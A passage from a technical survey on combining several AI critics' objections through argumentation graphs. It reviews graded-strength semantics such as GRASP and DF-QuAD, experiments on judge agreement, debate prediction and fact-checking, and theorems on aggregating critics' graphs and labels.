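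λ × (strongest supporter) − (1 − λ) × (strongest attacker)

where λ is the supporters' share of the total strength on both sides. In the bank transfer, O stays at 0.375 however many critics repeat A. If O also has one supporter of strength 0.5, its final strength is 0.625 with one copy of A, 0.525 with three and 0.438 with ten. Numbers still matter, but they cannot take O below 0.375.

Researchers have also proposed semantics that discount attackers according to how similar they are to each other. If the second and third copies of A each counted at a tenth of its strength, DF-QuAD would give O a strength of 0.356 instead of 0.211. Such discounting requires a measure of similarity. *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments* (2026) develops measures for arguments in formal logic, but the critics' arguments are in ordinary prose.

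In *ARGORA*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) organise a discussion among several AI experts into a graph. They found that paraphrased arguments often saturate the scores, so they remove near-duplicates before computing any strengths. Their system converts each statement into a vector and discards a new one if it is too close to those already in the graph. This measures similarity of wording, which can mislead. "The caller releases the lock before the write" and "the caller releases the lock after the write" differ by one word, but only the first is an objection. Two critics can also describe the same fault in very different words.

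### GRASP and agreement between judges

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) uses graded strengths to make AI judges more consistent. When several models read the same debate and rank its arguments, their rankings differ widely. In GRASP, each model only rates how strongly one argument attacks another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a formula then ranks the arguments.

Let W(Y, X) be the score for Y's attack on X. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and with the default settings the program repeats this update until the strengths settle:

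new s(X) = 0.1 × s(X) + 0.9 × (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)

The attack on X is the sum of W(Y, X) × s(Y) over all arguments Y. The defence of X comes from arguments that attack its attackers. For each path Z → Y → X, the program multiplies W(Z, Y) by W(Y, X) and by s(Z), and adds up the results. The weights 0.1 and 0.9 smooth the updates without changing where they can settle. Arguments have no base strengths, and a well-defended argument can score above 1. Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths converge when the weights on attack and defence are small. The default weights are usually too large for the proof to apply to dense graphs, although the updates converged on all of their small test graphs.

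The main test used 7,000 machine-written arguments on 50 debating motions, such as whether to abolish the minimum wage. Fifty debates had 40 arguments each, written by models working independently. Another 250 had 20 each, written by a single model that argued both sides in turn. Six other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 Chat and Gemini 3 Flash, acted as judges. Misra and colleagues measured agreement between the judges' rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

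| Method | Independent arguments | Debates in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Judges rank the arguments directly | 0.337 | 0.309 |
| Judges rank directly, with a definition of the criterion | 0.393 | 0.064 |
| GRASP | 0.623 | 0.626 |

Two judges ranking arguments directly disagreed on the order of about a third of all pairs, compared with about 19% when using GRASP. The improvement was smaller at the top of the rankings, the part that matters most to a developer with time for only a few objections. The overlap between two judges' top three arguments rose from 0.39 to 0.51 for independent arguments and from 0.41 to 0.49 for turn-based debates.

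Very little of this gain seems to come from the treatment of defence. GRASP's rankings closely follow the total attack on each argument, with a rank correlation of about −0.96. One variant rescales the attack scores so that its ranking almost exactly matches the order of total attack (a correlation of −1.00), and its judges still reach a tau of about 0.60. The gain more likely comes from the number of scores each judge gives under GRASP, which is 380 in a debate of 20 arguments and 1,560 in a debate of 40, so errors in individual scores tend to cancel out.

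### What GRASP's agreement measures

Misra and colleagues say that GRASP measures "structural sufficiency", as distinct from truth and persuasiveness. An argument is structurally sufficient if every argument that attacks it has an attacker of its own. This is weaker than Dung's notion of defence because the counterattack doesn't have to succeed. In the chain C → B → A → O, O passes because B attacks A, O's only attacker, although the grounded semantics rejects O. A also passes because C attacks B, so the claim that the function is safe (O) and the objection to it (A) both pass.

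GRASP's numerical scores are stricter than this definition. If every attack in the chain has a score of 1, A ends at 1.07, C at 1, O at 0.63 and B at 0.5. O ranks well below the objection that defeats it.

Judges can agree closely on rankings that are wrong. If they all sorted the arguments alphabetically, their tau would be 1. Agreement was practically the same when Misra and colleagues lowered GRASP's weight on defence from 0.6 to 0.25 and changed the smoothing, so it gives no reason to prefer either setting. But the two settings have opposite effects when critics repeat A in the graph B → A → O. Going from one copy of A to three raises O's strength from 1.07 to 1.12 at 0.6, and lowers it from 0.83 to 0.70 at 0.25.

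Judges can also agree on an argument because hardly anything contradicts it. In a debate over giving young voters extra weight in elections, one argument was that blockchain voting platforms could handle the weights securely. All six judges placed it in the top three of 40 arguments under GRASP, but between 17th and 39th when they ranked the arguments directly. It is a side issue, so few other arguments conflict with it. Among AI critiques, a complaint about confusing variable names might similarly outrank a serious objection that another critic disputes.

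Two of Misra and colleagues' experiments compare GRASP with human judgements. The first used 152 pairs of points and counterpoints from a debating website to test whether the models' attack scores picked out the real counterpoints. The real counterpoints scored 0.756 on average, compared with 0.382 for other arguments directed at the same point. However, the real counterpoint was the strongest attacker for only 23% of the points and among the top five for 67%. These results support using the scores as a rough guide to which arguments conflict.

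In the second experiment, Misra and colleagues used GRASP to predict which side human voters had found more convincing in 5,717 online debates. It was right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that structural strength differs from persuasiveness, but the same result would be expected if the scores had little to do with the quality of the arguments. The attack scores in this experiment came from RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model, so the graphs may have been poor.

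### Prakken's objection

Prakken, in *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, complains that graded accounts often do not say what kind of strength they measure. Drawing on Aristotle, he distinguishes three:

- *Logical strength* is how well an argument's premises support its conclusion, either taken alone or in the light of all the other relevant arguments.
- *Dialectical strength* is how well an argument has held up in a discussion, and how open it is to further challenge.
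- *Rhetorical strength* is how likely an argument is to persuade its audience.

These can conflict. A critic who explains each step of an objection may persuade more developers, but every added step can itself be attacked. Similarly, speakers can make an argument more persuasive by raising an objection to it and answering it, but many graded semantics rank any argument with attackers below one with none. GRASP's default settings do the opposite in B → A → O, where O scores 1.07 and B, which nothing attacks, scores 1. That ranking might be reasonable for a measure of persuasiveness, but GRASP is not meant to be one. It also violates a condition in Misra and colleagues' own tests, that unattacked arguments should not rank below attacked ones.

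Prakken also asks what the nodes in the graph represent. If they are statements, attacks and supports are reasons against and for them, and weighing them against each other makes sense. If they are whole arguments, with premises and inferences, a "supporter" may just be one of the argument's own steps. Counting it as extra strength would rate longer arguments as stronger, even though each extra step makes them easier to attack. Counting support from outside the argument can also mislead, because an argument with two supporters for one premise and none for the other is not obviously stronger than an argument whose single premise has one supporter.

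Counting attackers has a similar problem. Some semantics rank an argument with one attacker above an argument with two, even if the single attacker cannot be challenged and the other two can. In that case, only the argument with two attackers can still recover. For example, a claim facing one reproducible test failure is harder to defend than a claim facing two vague impressions.

Defenders of graded strengths can answer this last point with base strengths. If the test failure has a base strength of 1 and the impressions have 0.3 each, DF-QuAD reduces the first claim to 0 and the second only to 49% of its base strength. Prakken mainly discusses accounts without base strengths, so his example does not count directly against DF-QuAD or quadratic energy. But base strengths show only an attacker's current strength, and a developer deciding whether to keep investigating also needs to know whether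 anyone could still rebut that attacker.

Another answer is to treat the nodes explicitly as statements, as the title of *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (2024) does. This suits claims such as "the function is safe", and Prakken accepts that weighing reasons makes sense for them. It fits undercutting less well. Critic 2's reply removes a reason to believe that two requests can read the same balance, but DF-QuAD treats the reply as a reason to disbelieve that claim and cuts A's strength from 0.5 to 0.25. Giving each link its own weight, as one version of Qnt-Arg does, would let a developer weaken the inference without attacking the statement itself.

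A defender of graded strengths can also specify what the numbers mean. Potyka and Booth describe an argument's base strength as an initial belief in it, which suggests reading the final strength as a revised belief. A developer could test that reading by checking whether about 80% of the claims that score 0.8 turn out to be true. Misra and colleagues state what GRASP measures, so Prakken's complaint about unstated aims does not apply to them. But a claim can pass on structural sufficiency even when its only defence has failed, which is of little use to someone deciding whether to release code.

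*On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) restores the missing structure most directly, by assigning strengths to the assumptions from which arguments are built instead of to whole arguments. This could also help with repetition. If three critics all assumed that nothing outside the function protects the balance, their arguments would share a single assumption, and Critic 2's reply would need to weaken it only once.

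## Tests of whether argument graphs improve verdicts

An argument graph could improve reviews of AI output by making verdicts more accurate or more consistent, or by leaving a record that people can inspect and correct. Most experiments measure accuracy, and they show small gains on some tasks and losses on others. The gains often come from parts of the system other than the graph.

### Predicting how debates ended

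Han and colleagues tested Qnt-Arg on 2,186 true-or-false questions from six debate datasets. The questions were about whether a reply changed an online poster's mind, which side won a debate, whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case, and what Wikipedia editors decided about an article proposed for deletion. The researchers removed explicit statements of the outcome. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode off, wrote and assessed the arguments.

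Qnt-Arg was compared with ArgLLM, which Gabriel Freedman and colleagues published in 2025. ArgLLM asks a language model for one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it, and can then add a supporter and an attacker for each of those. The model scores the arguments, and the DF-QuAD formula uses the scores to calculate the claim's final strength. If the claim starts at 0.5 and has only one supporter and one attacker, the formal layer in effect just compares their scores, and the claim passes if the supporter's is at least as high as the attacker's.

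Qnt-Arg instead generates arguments from the perspectives of the debate's speakers. It scores each argument and the argument's link to its target separately. In the main version, the claim's starting strength is an estimate from Perplexity Decider, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one layer of arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.6% |
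| Vote among the speakers' generated arguments | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek reads Qnt-Arg's arguments and decides | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek answers directly | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek reads Qnt-Arg's whole graph, scores and starting estimate | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek reasons step by step | 75.6% |
| Majority vote over five DeepSeek answers | 76.4% |
| Decider answers directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 78.4% |

Qnt-Arg was the most accurate, but it beat Decider alone by only 1.4 percentage points, or 31 questions. ArgLLM did about nine points worse than DeepSeek answering directly.

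Much of Qnt-Arg's lead over DeepSeek came from Decider. Qnt-Arg's accuracy fell to 74.8% when the claim's starting estimate was set to 0.5, and to 75.3% when DeepSeek supplied the estimate. A vote over five DeepSeek answers reached 76.4%, so a developer with access only to DeepSeek would have got more accurate verdicts by voting than by building a graph.

The source of the arguments also mattered. Qnt-Arg still reached 72.4% without Decider's estimate or the separate scoring of links, compared with ArgLLM's 64.6% at the same depth. The main remaining difference between the two is that Qnt-Arg took its arguments from what real speakers had said. This is encouraging for a developer whose graph starts from critics' actual objections.

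The formula scored 78.4%, compared with 75.1% for DeepSeek reading the same graph. DeepSeek would have scored 77.0% by repeating Decider's estimate, so it often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. When neither method had Decider's estimate, the formula's lead over DeepSeek reading the arguments was less than one point.

The graph helped most when Decider's confidence was low. On the roughly 1,270 questions where Decider was at least 80% confident, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33, which leaves a net gain of 39 correct answers, or about four points, on the other 900 or so. A developer might therefore build a graph only when the initial verdict is uncertain.

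Rebuttals changed the verdict in one debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport. Decider gave a probability of 0.385 that the side in favour had gained more support. Including two rebuttals to that side's critics in the graph raised the claim's score from 0.492 to 0.526, so it correctly passed.

Accuracy in these tests means predicting what an audience, a court or a group of editors decided. A false argument can win a debate, so a method that scores well on them may not be good at finding real faults.

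### Checking facts against conflicting sources

Han and colleagues used Qlt-Arg, the system that directs attacks by credibility, for fact-checking, with each retrieved passage as an argument. A program computes the grounded extension. DeepSeek then reads every passage, its credibility score and the list of accepted passages, and gives the answer, so the graph informs the verdict without determining it.

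In one example, the question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the body of the same report attributed the hole to a tear caused by vomiting. DeepSeek answered yes when given only the passages. Qlt-Arg gave the body text a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body text defeated the headline, and DeepSeek correctly answered no.

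The table shows accuracy on three datasets with ten retrieved passages per question. Jev is another model that scores fixed answers, and ArgRAG is an earlier system that calculates graded strengths from the passages.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without passages | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek reads the passages | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Jev reads the passages | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
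| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Qlt-Arg only when the graph rejects a passage | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| *Questions on which the graph accepted every passage* | *73.1%* | *81.9%* | *93.5%* |

On most questions, the grounded extension accepted every passage, which gave DeepSeek no reason to prefer one over another. So Han and colleagues added a filtered version, which uses Qlt-Arg only when the graph rejects a passage and otherwise lets DeepSeek read the passages as usual. The filtered version beat DeepSeek's usual reading on all three datasets, and again with five passages per question, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. But the researchers designed the filter after seeing results on the same datasets, so it needs testing on new ones.

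The filter also shows where the gains came from. On CONFACT, Qlt-Arg beat DeepSeek reading the passages by 2.1 points when applied to every question, but by only 0.17 points, or about one question in 600, when applied only where the graph rejected a passage. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from questions on which the graph accepted every passage. It may have come from the credibility scores, the different prompt, or telling DeepSeek that nothing was rejected. AVeriTeC gives better evidence for the graph, because the filtered version's gain of 2.5 points came entirely from the 18% of questions on which the graph rejected something. However, DeepSeek also saw the credibility scores on those questions, so the scores may explain some of that gain.

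On CONFACT, the researchers tested the two kinds of information separately:

| What DeepSeek received with the passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 78.2% |
| Credibility scores | 78.5% |
| Acceptance labels | 76.7% |
| Both | 80.3% |

Acceptance labels on their own made DeepSeek less accurate. It may have treated "accepted" as "true", although the graph also accepts an unreliable passage that nothing contradicts. A low credibility score would flag such a passage. A developer who gives a model the labels on critics' objections should therefore include the evidence behind each one.

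Two other systems use the grounded extension to guide a language model's final answer. ArgCheck (2026) collects evidence for fact-checking and ranks the sources by priority, while LLM-ASPIC+ (2025) extracts preferences between rules. Han and colleagues describe both systems but did not test them. The results for Qlt-Arg suggest testing ArgCheck with only its source ranking and LLM-ASPIC+ with only its rule preferences, to see whether the grounded extension improves the answers.

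### Combining arguments from several models

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a graph that combines arguments from three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. GPT-4o-mini scores the arguments, and DF-QuAD produces the verdict. The three test sets each had 500 claims, half of them true, and covered common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine.

| Method | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medicine |
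|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini answers alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o-mini also rates the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The vote is a weak baseline because MArgE used GPT-4o-mini to help score the arguments and the vote did not. Even so, MArgE was less accurate than the vote on misconceptions when the claim's starting score was 0.5. Having GPT-4o-mini rate the claim itself raised MArgE's accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, far more than any other design choice.

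GPT-4o-mini alone is a better baseline. MArgE beat it by 3.5 points on misconceptions and by 1.0 point, or five claims, on multi-step reasoning, but did 2.7 points worse on medicine. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models lacked the medical knowledge. If so, arguments from weak critics can make a stronger judge less accurate, even when that judge scores the arguments.

Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA on seven sets of questions with known answers, using GPT-4o-mini for all three experts. They compared it with direct answers, answers to a prompt that asked for more reasoning, and a vote over three answers of each kind. ARGORA beat the best of these on four sets, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. Its largest gain was on TruthfulQA, where it scored 88.2% against 82.6%. On the medical questions in MedQA, it scored 81.6% against 82.2%.

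The votes were a weak baseline. All the answers came from the same model at a temperature of zero, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. ARGORA's experts also wrote further arguments for and against their answers, while the votes used only the three answers.

ARGORA's results on questions where its experts disagreed are more relevant to conflicting critics. On six of the seven sets, the graph corrected more errors than it introduced, compared with choosing the answer that scored highest before the supporting and attacking arguments were counted. This is some evidence that the arguments helped, but it does not show that a graph handles disagreement better than a judge who reads the same discussion.

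*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) applies ArgLLM to claims about future events from two forecasting sites. It merges the graphs of agents running on different models and compares the results with those of the individual agents, but not with direct answers or a vote. The full results for graphs with one layer of arguments and averaged scores cover 15 pairs of models on each site. The merged graph beat the better agent in 8 of these 30 cases when a model estimated the claim's starting strength, and in none when the starting strength was 0.5.

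Merging agents could also lower accuracy. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, Gorur and colleagues merged an agent that was right 81% of the time with one that was right 76% of the time, and the combination was right 68% of the time. Giving an agent news articles sometimes helped much more than merging. It raised the Gemma-2 model's accuracy on Metaculus questions from 68% to 81%.

Most of the models in these three studies are small or several years old. Current models make fewer mistakes when answering directly, so a graph has fewer to correct, but they may also write and score arguments better.

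### Consistency between runs

A solver always returns the same verdict for the same graph, but a language model may produce a different graph each time. Ng and colleagues ran each version of MArgE three times, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was at most 1.9 points. They do not give a standard deviation for GPT-4o-mini alone or for the vote in their main results, so it is unclear whether the graph made verdicts more stable.

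Stable accuracy also does not guarantee stable verdicts. Two runs could each judge 80% of the claims correctly and still disagree on 40% of them if their mistakes did not overlap. A developer who wants the same code to get the same verdict every time needs to measure how often individual verdicts change between runs.

Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with free debate between two models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Unlike MArgE, the debate required one model to defend the correct answer and the other to oppose it. With Llama and Phi as debaters, accuracy on misconceptions ranged from 59.4% to 84.2%. It was at least 82% when Llama defended the correct answer and at most 69% when Phi did, so the range mainly reflects which model was the better debater.

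The clearest gain in consistency is GRASP's closer agreement between judges, but that result concerns rankings of arguments, not verdicts that someone could check.

### A record that people can inspect and correct

ArgLLM, Qnt-Arg and MArgE use a formula to determine the verdict, so their graphs record exactly how the scores led to it, however accurate the method is. Qlt-Arg's graph provides no such record, because DeepSeek makes the final decision and can ignore the graph. Even a complete record explains only the calculation, not why a model gave an argument 0.7 instead of 0.4.

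ARGORA finds which arguments mattered by removing an argument's link to its target in the graph, recalculating the result and reporting the change. In the bank transfer, this would show the developer the direction and size of Critic 3's effect on the verdict, without prompting a model for an explanation.

A person can also correct an argument graph. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, by Dejl, Williams and Toni, tested this with ArgEval, a system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds a general argument graph for each treatment. Each argument has a condition, based for example on the patient's age. For a particular patient, a program removes the arguments whose conditions do not hold and calculates the treatment's score. Because every patient's graph comes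 from the same general graphs, a correction made for one patient also affects others.

The test case was an 85-year-old with a tumour in the thalamus. ArgEval ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, above a suitable drug. Dejl and colleagues adjusted the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions so that the system would classify tumours in the thalamus as unsafe to remove. Across 360 invented patients, the share of recommendations that matched the reference labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

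This is good evidence that one correction can spread through a system, but the size of the gain may not be typical. The patients were combinations of a few values for age, tumour location and three other characteristics, so a third of them had a tumour in the thalamus. The scoring was also lenient, because a score of exactly 0.5 fell within the ranges for "recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended" and could therefore match any label.

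Dejl and colleagues deliberately began with a version of ArgEval that had only moderate accuracy. The correction, a sentence about thalamic tumours, raised its accuracy to 87.8%, the same as the language model scored when answering directly. A fairer test of the graph would add that sentence to the language model's prompt and see whether its accuracy improved as much.

Before any corrections, ArgEval had no clear advantage in accuracy. Its best version scored 88.2% against 86.3% for direct answers from one language model, and 84.9% against 87.8% for direct answers from another. With the second model, accuracy ranged from 44.3% to 84.9% across ArgEval's eight versions, so a developer would need to choose the settings carefully. ArgEval used far less computation, because it builds the general graphs once and reuses them.

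These studies don't test whether ordinary users can find mistakes in such graphs. Jin, Ng, Dejl and their colleagues all leave user studies to future work, and the ArgRE evaluation compared ratings of decisions with and without explanations.

### What a direct test would need

These tasks differ from reconciling critiques of a model's output. Most of the systems wrote arguments for and against a single claim, and the tests checked whether the final answer was right. A developer with thirty objections to a program also needs to know which objections are correct, because an output can be rejected for the right reason, for the wrong one, or for a real but trivial fault.

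The graphs were also simpler than those that real disputes between critics may produce. ArgLLM, Qnt-Arg, MArgE, ARGORA and ArgEval all build trees, and Qlt-Arg's rule for directing attacks prevents cycles. The choice of semantics makes no difference without cycles, so these experiments cannot show which semantics a developer should use when critics attack each other.

A direct test would start with outputs whose faults are known. For code, researchers could add faults to copies of working programs, then run tests to confirm that each copy fails and each original passes. The originals are essential because a method that rejects everything would find every fault. Experts or further tests would also need to establish whether each objection is correct.

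Several critics would then review every output and reply to one another. The researchers would save these critiques and give the same ones to every method:

- a majority vote of the critics
- a single judge that reads the output and all the critiques
- the same judge reading the output without the critiques
- a graph whose attacks the same judge labels, with a solver computing the verdict
- the same graph with its attacks rearranged at random

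The single judge is the most important comparison, because it is the obvious alternative to a graph and much simpler to build. It should have a similar computing budget, since with the computation a graph needs to label every pair of objections, a judge could read the critiques many times and vote on its own answers. The rearranged graph would show whether the attacks matter or whether other information explains the gain, as may have happened with Qlt-Arg on CONFACT. People should also label the attacks by hand for some outputs, to separate errors in the graph from errors in the rule that evaluates it.

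The test should include outputs on which an argument graph and a vote are likely to give different verdicts. For example, several critics might repeat an objection that a single reply answers, or most critics might approve a program while one correctly identifies a fault. If the critics nearly always agree, both methods will produce the same verdicts and the test will reveal little.

The test would also have to be large. Suppose a graph and a single judge disagree on 10% of outputs, and the graph is two percentage points more accurate overall. Researchers would need about 2,000 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 outputs, they would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about four points, which is larger than most of the gains reported above.

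Researchers should report accuracy separately for faulty and correct outputs, since releasing a program that loses money costs more than rechecking a sound one. Repeating the whole process would show how often individual verdicts change. To test whether the graph is useful as a record, researchers could give it to some developers and give others a plain summary of the same critiques, then measure how many wrong verdicts each group catches and how long it takes.

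## Combining several critics' graphs or verdicts

In the bank transfer example, each critic contributed one argument and one attack, and the graph contained all of them. Critics can also disagree about the attacks themselves. One may accept a lock as an answer to an objection, while another reviewing the same code rejects it. The developer then has to derive one verdict from several graphs.

The developer could pool everything the critics reported into one graph, or hold a vote on each attack and compute the verdict from the attacks that pass. The developer could also compute labels from each critic's graph separately and vote on the labels. These methods can give different answers from the same critiques.

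### Three critics and three logs

Suppose three critics investigate a failed payment. Arguments a, b and c each rely on a different log file, and one argument attacks another if its log shows that the other log is unreliable.

| Critic | Attacks reported | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a → b, b → c | a, c | b |
| 2 | b → c, c → a | a, b | c |
| 3 | c → a, a → b | b, c | a |

None of these graphs has a cycle, so every semantics gives the same labels.

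If the critics vote on attacks, each of the three attacks gets two of the three votes. The majority graph is therefore the cycle a → b → c → a, in which no argument is accepted under any semantics. The developer would trust none of the logs, although every critic trusted two of them.

In a vote on labels, each argument also gets two of the three votes, so the developer would trust all three logs. But most critics think a discredits b, most think b discredits c, and most think c discredits a. No critic's graph allows accepting all three arguments together.

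Caminada and Pigozzi's *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* describes a similar problem called the discursive dilemma. Three European leaders agree that a bank should be bailed out if and only if its survival is critical and nationalising it is legal. The first leader accepts only that its survival is critical, the second accepts only that nationalisation is legal, and the third accepts both. Two of the three accept each condition, but two also oppose the bailout. The leaders have to choose between following their votes on the conditions and their vote on the bailout.

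### What each rule assumes

A quota rule keeps an attack if at least q critics report it. Pooling requires only one critic (q = 1), majority voting requires more than half, and unanimity requires all of them. For the logs, pooling and majority voting give the same cycle, while unanimity removes every attack, so all three arguments are accepted.

When a critic doesn't report an attack, pooling assumes the critic overlooked it, while majority voting assumes the critic rejected it. In the bank transfer example, Critic 1 reported only A → O, Critic 2 only B → A, and Critic 3 only C → B. Only one critic reported each attack, so a majority vote would remove them all and accept both the claim that the function is safe and the objection to it.

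A vote on attacks therefore makes sense only if every critic has considered every attack. Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, assume that all agents report on the same set of arguments. AI critics working in parallel don't meet this condition, but a developer can meet it by first collecting the arguments and then asking each critic, for every ordered pair, whether the first argument attacks the second. With three critics and thirty arguments, that takes 2,610 answers. Critics should be able to answer "don't know". Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic, in *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks*, mention earlier work that records ignorance separately from a judgement that there is no attack.

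The best quota depends on how many mistakes the critics make. Suppose 20 of the 870 ordered pairs are real attacks, and five critics label every pair. Each critic recognises a real attack with probability 0.6 and reports a false one with probability 0.05, and their errors are independent. On average, the combined graph contains:

| Critics who must report an attack | Real attacks kept | False attacks kept |
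|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 20 | 192 |
| 2 | 18 | 19 |
| 3 (majority) | 14 | 1 |

Pooling adds many false attacks to the graph. But if each critic had seen only part of the evidence and recognised each real attack with probability 0.3, a majority vote would keep only about 3 of the 20.

Distance-based merging instead picks the graph that differs least from the critics' graphs. Distance is usually the number of attacks that appear in one graph but not the other. For the logs, the three-way cycle differs from each critic's graph by one attack, for a total distance of 3. Each critic's own graph has a total distance of 4, so the method picks the cycle. With an odd number of critics, minimising the total always gives the majority graph, because each attack adds to the total separately.

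Another version minimises the largest distance first. Suppose two critics report the same four attacks and a third reports none. Minimising the total distance keeps all four attacks. Minimising the largest distance keeps any two of them, so there are six possible results, each equally far from every critic. This may be fair to the critics, but it's a poor way to find out which attacks are real.

Delobelle and colleagues also propose a way to resolve cycles. Their method weights each attack by the number of agents who report it, then removes attacks with the smallest total weight needed for at least one argument to be accepted. All three attacks between the logs have a weight of 2, so the method has no basis for choosing which one to remove. Removing any one of them restores one critic's graph.

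### Critics who agree on a verdict but not on the reasons

Combining critics' graphs by majority vote can lead to rejecting an argument that every critic accepts, even though it seems natural to require that unanimous acceptance be preserved. In an example from Delobelle and colleagues, three agents all report that b attacks a. Each also reports one attack on b, from a different argument each time, so all three reject b and accept a. The majority vote keeps b's attack on a but removes the attacks on b, because only one agent reports each. Nothing attacks b in the combined graph, so a is rejected.

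Delobelle and colleagues think this is the right result, because two of the three agents dispute each attack on b. For AI critics, whether it is right depends on what each critic has seen. Suppose a is the claim that the bank-transfer function is safe, and b is the objection that two requests can overlap. One critic answers that the caller holds a lock, another that the database refuses writes based on an outdated balance, and a third that a queue handles one request at a time. If the critics have examined and rejected one another's answers, the function has no defence that most of them believe. If each critic found its answer in a file that the others never opened, the function may have three good defences, and a vote would discard them all.

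Pooling can also overturn a unanimous verdict, sometimes rightly. Take the claim O that the function is safe and the objection A that requests can overlap, and add three arguments:

L: the caller holds a lock, so the requests cannot overlap
V: the database refuses writes based on an outdated balance
T: the service runs on two servers, each with its own memory and its own copy of the database

Critic 1 relies on the lock and notices that T defeats the database check. Critic 2 relies on the database check and notices that T defeats the lock:

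Critic 1: L → A, A → O, T → V
Critic 2: V → A, A → O, T → L

Both critics accept O, so a vote on their verdicts would pass the function. In the pooled graph, T defeats both L and V, so A stands and O is rejected. The results differ because each critic knew what was wrong with the other's defence, and only the pooled graph contains both facts.

### Which agreements survive

Chen and Endriss prove how far simple rules can preserve this kind of agreement. The rules they study keep every attack that all agents report, add none that no agent reports, and decide each attack only by which agents report it, a condition called independence. All quota rules meet these three conditions.

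If there are at least four arguments, any such rule that always preserves unanimous acceptance of an argument must be a dictatorship, meaning it always copies the same agent's graph. This holds for the grounded, preferred, complete and stable semantics, and for both credulous and sceptical acceptance. The table gives this result and several others.

| What all the agents' graphs have in common | Rules that guarantee the combined graph has it too | Minimum number of arguments |
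|---|---|---|
| A set is conflict-free | Any rule that adds no new attacks | None |
| A set is admissible | Only pooling, among rules that treat agents equally and never drop an attack for gaining support | 4 |
| A set is a stable extension | Pooling is one | None |
| There are no cycles | Only rules that give an agent a veto, if they treat all attacks alike | The number of agents |
| An argument is accepted | Only dictatorships | 4 |
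| A set is the grounded extension | Only dictatorships | 4 |
| A set is a preferred extension | Only dictatorships | 5 |

The logs illustrate the result about cycles. If Critic 1 could veto attacks, the majority graph would lose c → a, which Critic 1 did not report. This would remove the cycle, but the resulting graph would be identical to Critic 1's.

Pooling does best in the table, but it can leave arguments undecided even when the critics agree on them. Suppose Critic 1 reports x → y → z, and Critic 2 reports z → y → x. Both accept x and z and reject y. In the pooled graph every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty, although {x, z} is still a stable extension. Keeping only the attacks that both critics report is worse, because no attacks remain and y is accepted even though both critics reject it.

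These theorems concern guarantees, so a rule without such a guarantee may still preserve most agreements in practice. They also assume independence, so a rule that considers the whole graph at once can avoid them, for example by choosing the closest graph with some required property. Chen and Endriss note that such distance-based rules are computationally intractable in general, though that may matter little for small graphs of critiques.

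### Voting on labels

Rahwan and Tohmé, in *Judgement Aggregation Over Conflicting Arguments*, study agents who share one graph but label it differently. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) describes each agent's labelling as "a legitimate subjective evaluation", meaning it follows the three labelling rules. Such agents can disagree only if the graph has more than one complete labelling, which requires a cycle. If a solver computes the grounded extension of a shared graph, no vote is needed, because each graph has only one grounded extension.

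Rahwan and Tohmé prove that no voting rule can meet all of these conditions for every graph:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every combination of legitimate labellings.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter which agent submitted which labelling.
- *Systematicity*: arguments that receive the same labels from the same agents get the same collective label.
- *Unanimity*: if all the agents submit the same labelling, that labelling is the result.
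- *Collective rationality*: the result follows the labelling rules.

The earlier dispute about the lock shows why in the two-critic case. D₁ (the code releases the lock too early) and D₂ (it never releases the lock) attack each other and O. Critic 1 accepts D₁ and rejects the rest, while Critic 2 accepts D₂ and rejects the rest.

D₁ and D₂ each have one vote for "in" and one for "out", so anonymity and systematicity give them the same label. They can't both be in, because they attack each other, or both be out, because neither would have an attacker that is in, so both must be undecided. Both critics label O out, so unanimity and systematicity require the collective label to be out too. But an argument can be out only if one of its attackers is in, and O's attackers, D₁ and D₂, are both undecided.

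The simplest voting rule gives each argument its most common label. It meets every condition except collective rationality. Rahwan and Tohmé show that its result is a legitimate labelling exactly when three restrictions hold:

- No argument has a tie for its most common label.
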